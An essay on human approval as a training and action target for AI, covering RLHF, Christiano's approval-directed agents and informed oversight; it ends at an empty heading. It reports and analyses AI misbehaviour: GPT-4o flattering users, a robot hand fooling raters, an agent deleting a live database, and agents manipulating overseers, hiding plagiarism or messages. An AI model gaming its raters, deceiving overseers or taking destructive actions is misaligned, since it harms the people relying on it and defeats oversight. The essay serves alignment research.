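# Human approval as a target for AI when the person does not understand the plan

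## What it means to aim an AI at a person's approval

In work on AI safety, approval means a person's favourable judgement of something an AI system has done or proposes to do. One proposal for making AI safe is to have the system take the actions a person would approve of, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. More ordinarily, developers train models on people's ratings and make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer step by step) ask before taking certain actions. Each of these uses relies on the judgement of a person who may not understand what the AI is about to do.

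Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's customer database proposes to delete a table, describing the change as removing unused data to speed up the order page. The manager in charge cannot read the code, but the order page is slow and the description sounds sensible, so she approves. If nothing uses the table, the company gets a faster page. If the annual tax report draws on it, the company loses records it will need in April. She approves in both cases because she is judging the description, which is the same whether or not anything uses the table.

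The *principal* is the person for whose benefit an AI system acts. The *overseer* is whoever approves what the system does. The manager is both, since she answers for the company's interests and gives the permission. In other settings, the overseer is a paid rater who never meets the principal, or a second AI model used in place of a person.

### Three uses of approval

When approval is a *training target*, the overseer's ratings serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat at first switches the heater on and off at random, but after many trials it settles on a sensible rule, such as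 heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

An engineer can write the thermostat's reward in one line. Nobody has such a line for a helpful answer to a question, so developers take the reward from human judgement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in three steps, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out formally. First, people rate examples of the AI's output, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same request. Second, developers fit a *reward model*, a separate model that learns to imitate those judgements and can then score answers that no person has rated. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

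P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI itself to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here x is a request, y is the AI's answer and r is the reward model's score. The second term keeps the AI close to the model it started from, and β sets how strongly. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, Lambert reports about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

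The ratings used to train the model came from people other than its current user, long before it began work on the company's database. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of the raters in one OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and that roughly half were between 25 and 34. RLHF is also only one part of current training, which now includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

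Approval serves as an *action target* when the AI predicts how highly the overseer would rate each possible action in a situation and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. The best-known design of this kind is the approval-directed agent, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In the database case, the agent might compare deleting the table, archiving it and leaving it alone, predict ratings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and delete the table, all without the manager present. Unlike a model that learns habits in training and carries them into cases nobody rated, this agent makes a new prediction for every choice.

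The manager's own yes answers a *permission request*, a pause in which an AI asks a person to allow or refuse a particular action. Anthropic documents a typical one for its coding agent, Claude Code. The user sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a question about whether to proceed. If the user answers yes, the command runs. A no without a comment ordinarily stops the agent's turn, while a no with a comment gives the agent a reason and lets it continue. The user can also answer yes and tell the program not to ask again. For many commands, this saves a rule that covers later sessions in the same project, so one answer can approve actions the agent has not yet proposed.

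The overseer receives a proposed action and permits or refuses it. This decision does not retrain the model. The developer or the user decides in advance which actions require a request. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, requests approval before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these requests go to the user unless a setting routes them to a reviewer agent. Claude Code has a comparable mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. With either setting, the overseer is a model, and the person approves only by turning the setting on.

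### Approval given, predicted and hypothetical

*Actual* approval is what an overseer expresses, such as the manager's yes or a rater's choice between two answers. *Predicted* approval is a model's estimate of what the overseer would express. Much of the approval in RLHF is predicted, since people judge a limited set of examples and the reward model scores the rest. An AI that acts on predicted approval can go wrong because the model mispredicts the overseer's response or because the overseer misjudges the action.

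*Hypothetical* approval is the approval a person would give with more time, facts or help than they have. Christiano's design uses hypothetical approval, since the agent estimates how the overseer would rate an action "if he considered it at length". In a more concrete version, the agent estimates what number between 0 and 1 the overseer would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

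A person's actual, predicted and hypothetical approval may not all agree. Suppose an AI asks a manager whether it may delete a database table, and she says yes at four o'clock after reading one line. A system that knows her habits would correctly predict that answer, but she would have said no after an afternoon with a database engineer. A system that aims at her actual approval deletes the table, while one that aims at her hypothetical approval, and estimates it well, keeps it. Hypothetical approval is hard to check because it leaves no record. Checking the estimate means giving the manager her afternoon with the engineer, and doing that for every decision would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

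### Approving an action and approving its outcome

An overseer can judge an action by what is known when the AI chooses it or by its results. For example, a manager might approve a deletion, then object in April when she finds that it removed tax records she needs. In chess, an AI that seeks approval for each move plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, as Arbital's essay concedes, whereas an AI that seeks only to win may play moves the overseer would have called blunders.

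Christiano also shows how a rating that depends on the outcome can mislead. An AI is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and the AI crosses. Christiano suggests two corrections. The overseer can reserve high ratings for actions that were sound given what the AI knew, or can punish a wrong crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. The second correction has to be quite precise. If a collapse scores 0 and every correct choice scores 1, the AI stays off the bridge only when needless caution lowers the rating by less than about 0.01.

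Ratings in RLHF fall somewhere between the two. The rater typically sees a request and a finished answer, which is the outcome of the model's writing. But if the answer is advice, the rater judges it before anyone has followed it.

### Why approval looked attractive

A literal instruction, even with exceptions added, rules out only the failures its author thought of. Lambert's thermostat is rewarded only for temperature, so a rule that keeps the room at 70°F with the windows open scores as well as one that does so with them shut, regardless of the heating bill. Similarly, an instruction to cut the company's database costs allows an AI to delete backups unless someone thought to exclude them.

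A person who judges each case as it comes does not need to list them all in advance. The manager may never have thought about backups, but she will still refuse when an agent tells her that it intends to delete them. Christiano uses this argument to support approval as the target for an agent's actions. In an unforeseen situation, the agent does what its overseers most approve of, so they don't have to decide what that is until the situation arises. He adds that a careless overseer would get a lackadaisical agent, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal would actively work against its users. Casper and colleagues say that one advantage of training with RLHF is that people can convey a goal without writing a reward function. They add that judging an output can be easier than demonstrating a good one.

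They also credit RLHF with reducing *reward hacking* compared with hand-written rewards. Reward hacking is earning a high rating or reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say it occurs when training moves a model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward but lower the true objective. Training uses the proxy in place of the true objective, which nobody can measure directly.

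Human approval is also a proxy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version was extremely flattering to users. Lambert quotes an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea. He explains that ratings can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. Raters can cause this without wanting flattery as a policy, if they tend to prefer the warmer of two answers.

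The argument for approval therefore assumes that the overseer can tell a good action from a bad one when it comes up, and it leaves open what happens when the overseer cannot judge the action.

### Two kinds of ignorance

An overseer may fail to judge an action because they cannot see a relevant fact. This can happen even to an expert such as Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online platform for data engineering courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes an evening in February 2026 when he was using Claude Code to set up a website. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform started to build everything again. He saw a long list of new resources, knew it made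 no sense, and stopped the agent.

He then asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched the old Terraform folder for it to consult. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it would run Terraform's destroy command because that was the cleanest way to remove what Terraform had built. This "looked logical" to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of coursework. Amazon's cloud service restored it from a hidden copy 24 hours later.

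Grigorev's approval was looser than the manager's, since he describes letting a command run but doesn't mention answering any question about it. He told Nolan (2026), for the Fortune report *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that he hoped others would build safeguards into their work. He didn't lack skill, since earlier the same evening he had seen a telling fact on his screen and immediately drawn the right conclusion from it.

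An overseer can have all the relevant facts and still not understand what follows from them. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They distinguish such failures from those caused by hidden facts, which they call partial observability. Their example of partial observability is a robotic hand trained on human ratings, which learned to move between the raters and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

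They class partial observability as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could deal with it. They class the inability to evaluate hard tasks as fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is not a form of RLHF. They call this division soft, and the two kinds of ignorance do overlap. A person short of time or attention can miss a fact that is on the screen. David Loker of the code-review firm CodeRabbit described to Nolan a piece of AI-written code that looked perfectly valid but rested on false assumptions about his company's own system. It might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the database. A reviewer could miss the fault because they didn't know the system, or because they knew it well but didn't connect it with the code.

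The remedies still differ. The manager would probably have refused if the agent had told her that the tax report reads the table, since she knows what a tax report is. If it had sent her the complete deletion script instead, she would have had more information but would still have decided based on the one-line description.

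## Christiano's approval-directed agent

Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014, using the example of an AI called Arthur and his human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

A goal-directed agent ranks actions by how well it expects them to bring about some state of the world. When told to make the order page fast, it deletes the database table if it expects that to speed up the page most. Arthur deletes the table only if it expects Hugh to rate deletion above archiving the table or leaving it alone. Hugh may well care about the page's speed, but that affects Arthur's choice only through his ratings. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, formally models such agents and notes that Christiano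 considers it crucial for the overseer to look only at the action, without observing its consequences.

The same rule can apply to very small decisions. In Arbital's essay, Christiano describes a function he had written that used a simple heuristic to pick one of two methods for the next step of an optimisation. It did a mediocre job. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The program would then have followed the prediction, or asked him for more labels where it needed them.

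For larger decisions, the designer has to tell the system what "Hugh's rating" means. If the system understands ordinary language, the designer can ask it what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. If it handles only exact mathematical statements, the designer has to write out Hugh's reflection as an algorithm, and Christiano is "pretty hesitant" about his own attempts to do so. The designer can instead give the system examples of Hugh's ratings and let it generalise. Christiano felt less comfortable with this version and said he wouldn't want to use it where the stakes were high. He later wrote that this version most resembles the systems he had come to focus on, which learn almost everything through gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains neural networks.

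### The limit of the lesser ability

If Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings well, no other way of choosing actions would earn higher ones. The actions can still be poor, because Hugh's judgement may be poor. Christiano says that whichever of the two is less able limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Suppose the best way to speed up the order page is to add an index, a lookup structure that lets the database find rows without reading a whole table. If Arthur never thinks of an index, it can't add one. If Arthur thinks of it but Hugh would see no point in it, Arthur predicts a low rating and does something else.

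According to Christiano, one reason Hugh would still use Arthur is that Hugh doesn't have to do the rating himself. Arthur only predicts the rating, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once while he relaxes. Arthur can also estimate what Hugh would say after far more thought than a real decision would justify, or with powerful computers and many assistants to help him. With that much thought or help, Hugh would have found out what an index does, so Arthur adds the index.

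Imaginary thinking time helps only up to a point. Christiano warns that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. A few hours at Hugh's desk under normal conditions would be easier to predict, but Hugh would also learn less. Training on examples limits the time further, since someone has to do the thinking to produce them. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines people interacting with existing AI systems for perhaps a week. He calls it a big open question whether this would leave a person well enough informed to evaluate the AI's decisions.

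Hugh can also judge smaller decisions. In chess, he could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine instead of its final moves. A player who can't tell whether a sacrifice wins can still tell that it makes sense to check the opponent's captures first. Christiano expects that if Arthur makes billions of such choices each second, each as Hugh would after long thought, the whole system will be much smarter than Hugh. Some of its moves may then be too subtle for Hugh to understand. Christiano calls this "a feature, not a bug", but Hugh can no longer judge those moves directly and has to rely on his ratings of the small steps.

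Christiano's last answer is that Hugh can become a stronger overseer as Arthur becomes a stronger agent. Arthur can advise Hugh while Hugh rates its actions, help him define a better overseer, or itself oversee a more capable successor. Christiano expects this process to work if the early overseers approve of handing over to more powerful ones and can recognise appropriate improvements. Recognising improvements is the harder condition, because an overseer who mistakes a bad change for an improvement hands the job to a worse overseer.

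In an Arbital essay on what he calls act-based agents, Christiano says that users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though a person could take days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. He adds that if people can't understand how an action helps them, "then that action doesn't get taken". This is true of an overseer who refuses whatever she doesn't understand, but the manager in the database case approved a deletion she didn't understand. If the tax report needed the table, the company is worse off than if she had never used an agent, since she wouldn't have deleted the table on her own. The lesser ability therefore limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, but not how bad they can be.

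### Why Christiano expects mild failures

Christiano accepts that Hugh will make mistakes, but he expects Hugh's carelessness to make Arthur careless, not hostile. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. Arthur has no such reason, and it shuts down if Hugh would rate shutting down highly, even if it calculates that it could serve him better by carrying on. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's reasoning or to the choice of overseer, so an early design mistake need not be permanent.

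He makes the same claim for act-based agents in general, which include two other designs. An *imitation learner* takes the action the user would tell it to take. A *narrow value learner* takes the action the user would prefer based on her short-term preferences, rather than on what she ultimately wants from life. All of these agents have only as much foresight as the user, and Christiano thinks this is partly why they are robust. Even a very rough model of a person is enough to predict that she wouldn't approve of being killed. An AI whose model of her is wrong, but anywhere near right, will still ask her what to do and won't manipulate her.

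The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. As Christiano reports the objection, a system that learns to predict people might settle on a general rule, such as "people approve of whatever maximises expected utility", with a notion of utility that differs from theirs. It might then follow that rule and do something irreversible. Christiano replied that any person would find this a comically bad prediction, but he acknowledged that it might seem so only because people are good at predicting people. Another researcher, Ryan Carey, argued that a rough model may be safe for actions close to what people ordinarily do, but that an AI searching all possible actions for the best one can arrive at an action the model gets badly wrong. His objection applies directly to Arthur, which takes whatever action has the highest predicted rating.

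Christiano says that people would quickly notice the effects of Hugh's carelessness, "unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake". This exception is less rare than "deliberately" suggests, because Hugh can approve of concealment without meaning to. Suppose an alert goes off whenever a backup fails, and Arthur proposes switching it off because it interrupts people. A careless overseer approves because he wants fewer interruptions. The backups then keep failing unnoticed until someone needs one, even though Arthur isn't hostile and nobody meant to hide anything.

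Christiano's claim that a careless Hugh gets a careless Arthur still holds in this example. His claim that someone will soon notice is weaker, because it requires Hugh to be careful about the actions that keep him informed. Carelessness can also do permanent damage before anyone notices. Grigorev's agent deleted his course platform even though it was not working against him, and he got the data back only because Amazon had a copy he couldn't see.

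Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. This safeguard doesn't depend on Arthur's predictions. Arthur can't always tell a correct prediction from a confident mistake, so asking only when unsure would miss some of the cases where asking matters most.

### How Hugh should rate a risk

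If Arthur always knew what Hugh would say, Hugh could rate the best action 1 and everything else 0, and Arthur would follow his instructions. Ratings between 0 and 1 matter because Arthur is usually uncertain. If Hugh used only 1 and 0 in the bridge example, Arthur would cross despite its 1% doubt, because the rating it expects would reflect how likely a mistake is but not how bad it would be.

Hugh can put the cost into the ratings. Christiano gives no figures, but suppose a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse −1000 and a detour 0.9:

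Driving: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.01

Detour: 0.9

The detour now scores much higher than the crossing, so Arthur takes it. But Christiano's procedure uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which the same ratings become 1 for a safe crossing, about 0.9999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse. This is why the repair needs such precise ratings.

Christiano's other repair is to rate the action by what Arthur knew, so the detour gets the 1 because of Arthur's doubt. Hugh doesn't need to calibrate an extreme penalty, but he must know what Arthur knew. If Arthur predicts that Hugh will wrongly assume it had inspected the bridge, it again expects a high rating for driving. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both repairs, and that both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. The design therefore already depends on *informed oversight*, the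 condition that the overseer can take into account everything the AI knows that bears on how good an action is.

### Why Arthur does not try to raise its ratings

It might seem that an agent looking for high ratings would look for ways to make Hugh more generous. Christiano says that Arthur would not, even in the version that learns from examples and predicts what Hugh will enter later. In a discussion of the essay, he gave the case of an action X that causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2. In every situation, however, Hugh rates another action, Y, 0.1 above X. If Hugh would otherwise give X a rating of 0.5, his ratings are:

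| | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If Arthur does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If Arthur does Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An ordinary reward-maximiser expects to receive a rating of 0.7 if it does X and 0.6 if it does Y, so it does X. Arthur instead estimates how Hugh would rate both actions in the same situation. Y's estimated rating is 0.1 higher whether or not Arthur expects Hugh to be in a generous mood, so Arthur does Y.

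The argument relies on the 0.8 that Hugh gives Y when Arthur has done X. Ordinary feedback never produces this rating, because Hugh rates only what Arthur actually does. He would record 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, and a system trained on those ratings would learn to prefer X. Christiano's proposal therefore requires Hugh to also rate actions that Arthur did not take.

Hugh's ratings might also change in a way that favours the action that changed them. One commenter imagined an argument so powerful that Hugh would adopt alien values on reading it and then approve of having read it. Suppose that Hugh as he is now would rate leaving him alone at 0.9 and showing him the argument at 0, while the altered Hugh would rate them at 0 and 1. Let p be the probability, in Arthur's estimate, that it will show him the argument. The expected ratings are:

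Leaving Hugh alone: 0.9 × (1 − p)

Showing him the argument: p

Arthur does better by showing Hugh the argument once p exceeds about 47%. Whether Arthur expects to manipulate Hugh or to leave him alone, its expectation is self-fulfilling. Christiano granted that it was hard to know which would happen, but he still thought this better than a reward-maximiser, which would compare 0.9 with 1 and manipulate Hugh every time.

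Another objection is that someone other than Hugh might find a way to enter ratings. Christiano notes in Arbital's essay that forged ratings might influence Arthur as soon as it expects them, before anyone has entered them. In the most extreme case, Arthur's changed behaviour gives the attacker the chance to enter them. Christiano came to regard outside actors as the main vulnerability of the version that learns from examples.

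He proposed that the designer protect against this by restricting Arthur to actions too small to contain a whole plan for taking control, and by defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. Under that definition p no longer matters, because the unaltered Hugh rates the manipulation 0. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, describes the same principle for an agent that judges future plans by its current utility function, which is its present measure of how good things are. Such an agent gains nothing by altering the function. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends approval-direction on similar grounds.

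Neither protection applies while Hugh is looking at a proposal to rate it. Christiano concedes, in Arbital's later essay, that if people rate proposed actions, the system has an incentive to propose actions that distort their judgement merely by being seen. He says some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. A proposal can also mislead in much milder ways, without changing anything the manager values, as the one-line description of the deletion did.

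### Approval for Arthur's reasoning

Hugh can misjudge actions even if nobody manipulates him. Christiano admits that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. The alignment researcher Alex Turner later developed this into a general objection to agents that aim for a high evaluation.

Christiano's remedy is to apply the approval rule to Arthur's reasoning as well. Arthur should perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly, not because it helps to predict or raise Hugh's ratings. Suppose Arthur could compare a thousand descriptions of the deletion to find the one Hugh is most likely to approve. An agent that maximises approval has a reason to run this search, but an internally approval-directed Arthur doesn't run it, because Hugh would condemn the search if he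 saw it. Christiano argues that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly add up to behaviour he approves of, just as steps that each maximise some quantity add up to behaviour that maximises it.

The remedy would stop Arthur from hunting for Hugh's mistakes, but Arthur can also come across one without looking. In the database case, Arthur might list the tables the order page needs, notice that one table isn't among them, and describe the deletion in a single line because the manager likes short messages. She would approve of each of these steps and of the deletion itself, and the tax report would still lose its data. Had she known that reports read tables directly, she would have given a higher rating to checking the reports first.

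One commenter pointed out that internal approval-direction moves the errors in Hugh's ratings down one level. Christiano answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes actions to him, but conceded that even a dumb process will find actions on which Hugh performs poorly if it searches far enough. Moving the errors may still help, because Hugh can probably recognise a search for persuasive wording more easily than he can spot the flaw in the plan that the wording would have persuaded him to approve. It helps much less when the flaw is a missing check that neither Hugh nor Arthur thought of.

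It is also unclear how to build such an agent. Approval can't guide every operation, because a computer has to move data around even to work out what Hugh would approve of. Below some level, Arthur has to run on code and learned habits that someone chose because they tended to produce approved behaviour. Above that level, Christiano considers selecting each internal decision either for its effect on the rating of Arthur's final action or for a rating of its own. He prefers separate ratings. But neural networks are usually trained by adjusting internal steps according to the final result, and he concedes that if this link is too crude, the system may in effect follow the other standard. He finds even that acceptable, although it exposes Hugh to the danger Christiano described in 2014. Training would then favour any internal habit that raises Hugh's ratings, including habits that exploit what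 Hugh doesn't understand.

In 2014 Christiano asked whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it, and called this probably the most important follow-up question. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. He then thought that searching through possible agents and judging them only by their behaviour probably couldn't produce such an agent, because one that maximised Hugh's reported approval in tests might behave differently outside them. He later withdrew that conclusion and wrote that such a search, or gradient descent, probably could.

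## What the overseer must know for approval to track benefit

An agent that seeks approval ranks actions by the rating it expects for each, but the principal wants them ranked by how much good they do. Christiano discussed when these two rankings agree in his 2016 essays on "adequate oversight" and the "informed oversight problem". Whether they agree depends on what the agent and the principal each know.

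Suppose the database agent has two plans. Plan P deletes the table. The company gains 10 if nothing uses it and loses 60 if the annual tax report depends on it. This dependence is the hidden fault, and one table in ten has it. Plan S keeps the table and adds memory to the server, for a certain gain of 2. To someone who doesn't know whether this table has the fault, P is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3

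which is slightly better than S. More generally, if the fault has probability q, P is worth 10 − 70q. This equals 2 when q is 8/70, or about 11.4%, so anyone who thinks the fault likelier than that should prefer S.

### When the overseer knows everything the agent knows

Suppose the manager rates each plan at her honest estimate of its benefit to the company, and she knows everything the agent knows and perhaps more. Suppose also that they share a *prior*, meaning they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information.

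Write U(a) for the benefit of action a, A for the agent's information and B for the manager's. Her rating of the action is E[U(a) | B], its average benefit given what she knows. The agent may not know all of B, so it averages over the ratings she might give:

E[ E[U(a) | B] | A ] = E[U(a) | A]

The left side is the rating the agent expects, and the right side is the agent's own estimate of the benefit. They are equal by the law of iterated expectations, which applies because B includes everything in A. The manager's estimate may turn out higher or lower than the agent's, but the agent can't predict which. If it could, it would already have changed its own estimate. The equality holds for every action, so the action with the highest expected rating is also the one the agent expects to be most beneficial.

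Suppose only the manager knows whether the table has the fault. She rates P at 10 if it doesn't and −60 if it does. The agent expects a rating of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3, which is also its own estimate of P, so it proposes P. One time in ten the rating is −60, but nobody with the agent's knowledge could have chosen better. If the agent also knew that the table had the fault, it would expect −60 for P and propose S.

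The manager doesn't have to be right about everything. *Informed oversight*, by Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016), requires only that the overseer's rating be an *efficient* estimate of the benefit relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't foresee errors in it. A manager who overrates some plans and underrates others does no harm if the agent can't tell which are which, but errors the agent can predict are a problem.

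### When only the agent knows

Now suppose the agent has found the line in the tax script that reads the table, but the manager hasn't. She still rates P at 3 and S at 2. The agent estimates P at −60 but proposes it because it expects a rating of 3. The agent receives that rating, and the company loses 60.

The agent hasn't lied, and the manager hasn't been careless, since 3 is the correct estimate given her information. The agent compares ratings, and a fault she doesn't know about doesn't affect them.

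If the agent always knows whether the fault exists, the company's average gain depends on how the manager decides:

| How the manager decides | Average gain |
|---|---|
| She refuses P because she can't rule out the fault | 2 |
| She approves P on her own estimate | 3 |
| She learns what the agent knows, and approves P only if there is no fault | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 |

The agent's knowledge could therefore add 6.2 to the average decision, and approval based on the manager's own estimate captures none of it. Refusing everything she can't fully check does even worse here, and is hard to do consistently because almost any plan has some effects she can't trace.

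Because this example has only two plans, approval at least does no worse than it would with an ignorant agent, which would also propose P every time. An agent that searches through many plans may favour flawed ones because their flaws make them look good.

### When the priors differ

The manager and the agent can also disagree when they have the same evidence about the table. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a fault at 20% and the manager puts it at 10%. The agent then values P at −4, and the manager values it at 3. The agent expects a rating of 3, so it proposes P, although it estimates that S is better by 6.

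The disagreement matters because the break-even point of 11.4% lies between their two estimates. If the manager estimated 5% and the agent 10%, they would value P at 6.5 and 3, and both would choose it.

The agent's 20% estimate might come from experience with thousands of other databases, in which case the manager would revise her own estimate if she had the same information. But it might only reflect a different starting point, and then she could learn everything the agent knows and still disagree. An agent that maximises approval follows her estimate, even though the derivation doesn't show whose estimate is better for the company.

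Different priors don't matter when the evidence is decisive. A manager who has read the relevant line of the tax script rates P at −60, whatever she thought before. Priors still matter for questions the evidence leaves open, and there may be many of these in a large plan.

### Why a cleverer overseer is not enough

Choosing an overseer who is more capable than the agent may not be enough to meet the condition. In a survey of open research problems, Taylor et al. (2016) say that approval-direction relies on the assumption that a smarter agent with time to deliberate can adequately oversee a simpler one, and they doubt that this holds in general.

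Their example, which follows Christiano, is an AI that writes novels. It may be much less intelligent than its human reader, but it can copy an existing novel and disguise the copying with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search then finds nothing, although anyone who compared the two books would see the resemblance. The AI needs only one book to copy from, and the reader has to find that book to detect the copying. If the library holds a million books and the reader has time to compare a thousand, the chance of finding the right one is 0.1%.

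The AI needs no special ability to know which book it copied, because it did the copying. jessicat writes that while selecting its action, the agent may think thoughts that the overseer doesn't. The manager may understand the company's accounts far better than the database agent, and could confirm the fault in a minute if someone showed her the right line. But that line is in one script among hundreds, and the agent opened that script only because it was searching for the table's name.

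More feedback doesn't necessarily help either. Taylor distinguishes informed oversight from *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI when human feedback is expensive. Even if feedback were free, a manager could review every proposal the agent makes and still not know about the tax script.

Christiano also had a toy model that counts only queries, the number of times each side may look up the value of a function. In a numerical version, close to one of Taylor's examples, the function turns any 40-bit string into a 100-bit string, and finding which input produced a given output requires trying inputs one by one. The principal wants a random 100-bit string that did not come from the function. An honest agent tosses a coin 100 times, while a cheating agent uses one query to look up the output for some input and hands that over.

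Suppose the overseer can make a million queries, a million times as many as the agent can. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so her chance of finding the one the agent used is still less than one in a million, and she has to give the honest string and the dishonest one practically the same rating.

If a cheating agent revealed its input, the overseer could confirm the cheating with a single query. An honest agent has no comparable evidence to offer, because there is no short proof that no input produces its string. Taylor considers rewarding the agent for generating its string in a provably random way, but finds that this doesn't extend well to other problems.

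In another of her examples, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid that has many solutions. The overseer can solve the puzzle herself, but most of her solutions don't match the agent's part, so she can't tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution. The agent can prove that its work is good by supplying the rest of the grid. A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, which carries the same text, points out this difference and asks how an overseer can elicit the negative arguments when only bad behaviour has a short proof. The database case is closer to the toy model than to the Sudoku, because one line of code proves that the tax report uses the table, while proving that nothing uses it requires checking every script.

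The overseer could look at the agent's reasoning as well as its action. She would then have all of its information if she could interpret what she saw, which Taylor notes requires some understanding of how the agent thinks. If the agent opened the tax script, a log of its file accesses will show that, but no such log exists when an AI novelist reproduces from memory a book it absorbed in training.

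### Paying the agent to explain

If the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, the designer can reward the agent for telling the overseer. Taylor describes Christiano's suggestion that the agent produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate the action. If the agent writes a story, the report might list the works that the story copies or refers to. The report should be as informative as possible, even when this lowers the action's rating.

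The simplest reward adds two numbers: the overseer's rating of the action and a score for how informative the explanation was. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes how this goes wrong, and the database example shows the same thing. Suppose the score is the number of points by which the explanation moves the manager's rating, multiplied by a weight w. The agent knows that the fault exists. If it says so, the manager's rating of P drops from 3 to −60, a change of 63 points. The agent's rewards are:

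| Proposal | Reward | With w = 0.5 | With w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, without mentioning the fault | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| P, with the fault disclosed | −60 + 63w | −28.5 | 66 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When w is below 1, the agent proposes P without disclosing the plan's fault. When w is above 1, it proposes P and discloses the fault. It now prefers P because of the fault, since a harmless plan would give it less to disclose. The manager can refuse if the agent has to ask before acting, but she has still trained it to look for bad plans whose faults it can disclose.

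S doesn't win at any weight, because a bonus for explaining doesn't reduce the 3 that the agent gets for keeping quiet. The designer could also reward the agent for information about plans it rejects. Proposing S with a warning about P would then earn 2 + 63w, which is more than either version of P earns once w exceeds 1/63. But the agent would then have a reason to invent terrible plans so that it could warn against them, which wastes the manager's time but is less dangerous than proposing them.

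The kind of report also matters. A list of sources can expose plagiarism, but it wouldn't expose a message hidden in the fine detail of a picture, another of Taylor's examples. She and her co-authors say it isn't clear what kind of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offence nobody had considered.

Saunders proposes that the overseer learn from explanations over time. She rates each action before reading its explanation, using what she learned from earlier ones. She rewards an explanation only for new information. The first time the agent finds a table with the fault, its best move is to propose P and disclose the fault, for a reward of 3 + 63w. The manager then learns to check what reads a table before she rates its deletion. The next time, she rates P at −60 and gives no reward for the same explanation. Training treats each proposal as a separate episode, so the agent has no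 reason to save a trick for later.

This removes the conflict between explaining well and scoring well, but each trick still works once. If the agent carries out the plan before the manager reads the explanation, the company loses 60 the first time. Saunders adds that training becomes harder when each type of explanation earns a high reward only once. The agent may also be able to deceive the overseer before it can explain the deception clearly, and she can't detect the problem in the meantime. The method doesn't help when she learns nothing about other cases from the explanation of a deception.

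### Penalties that grow as detection becomes rarer

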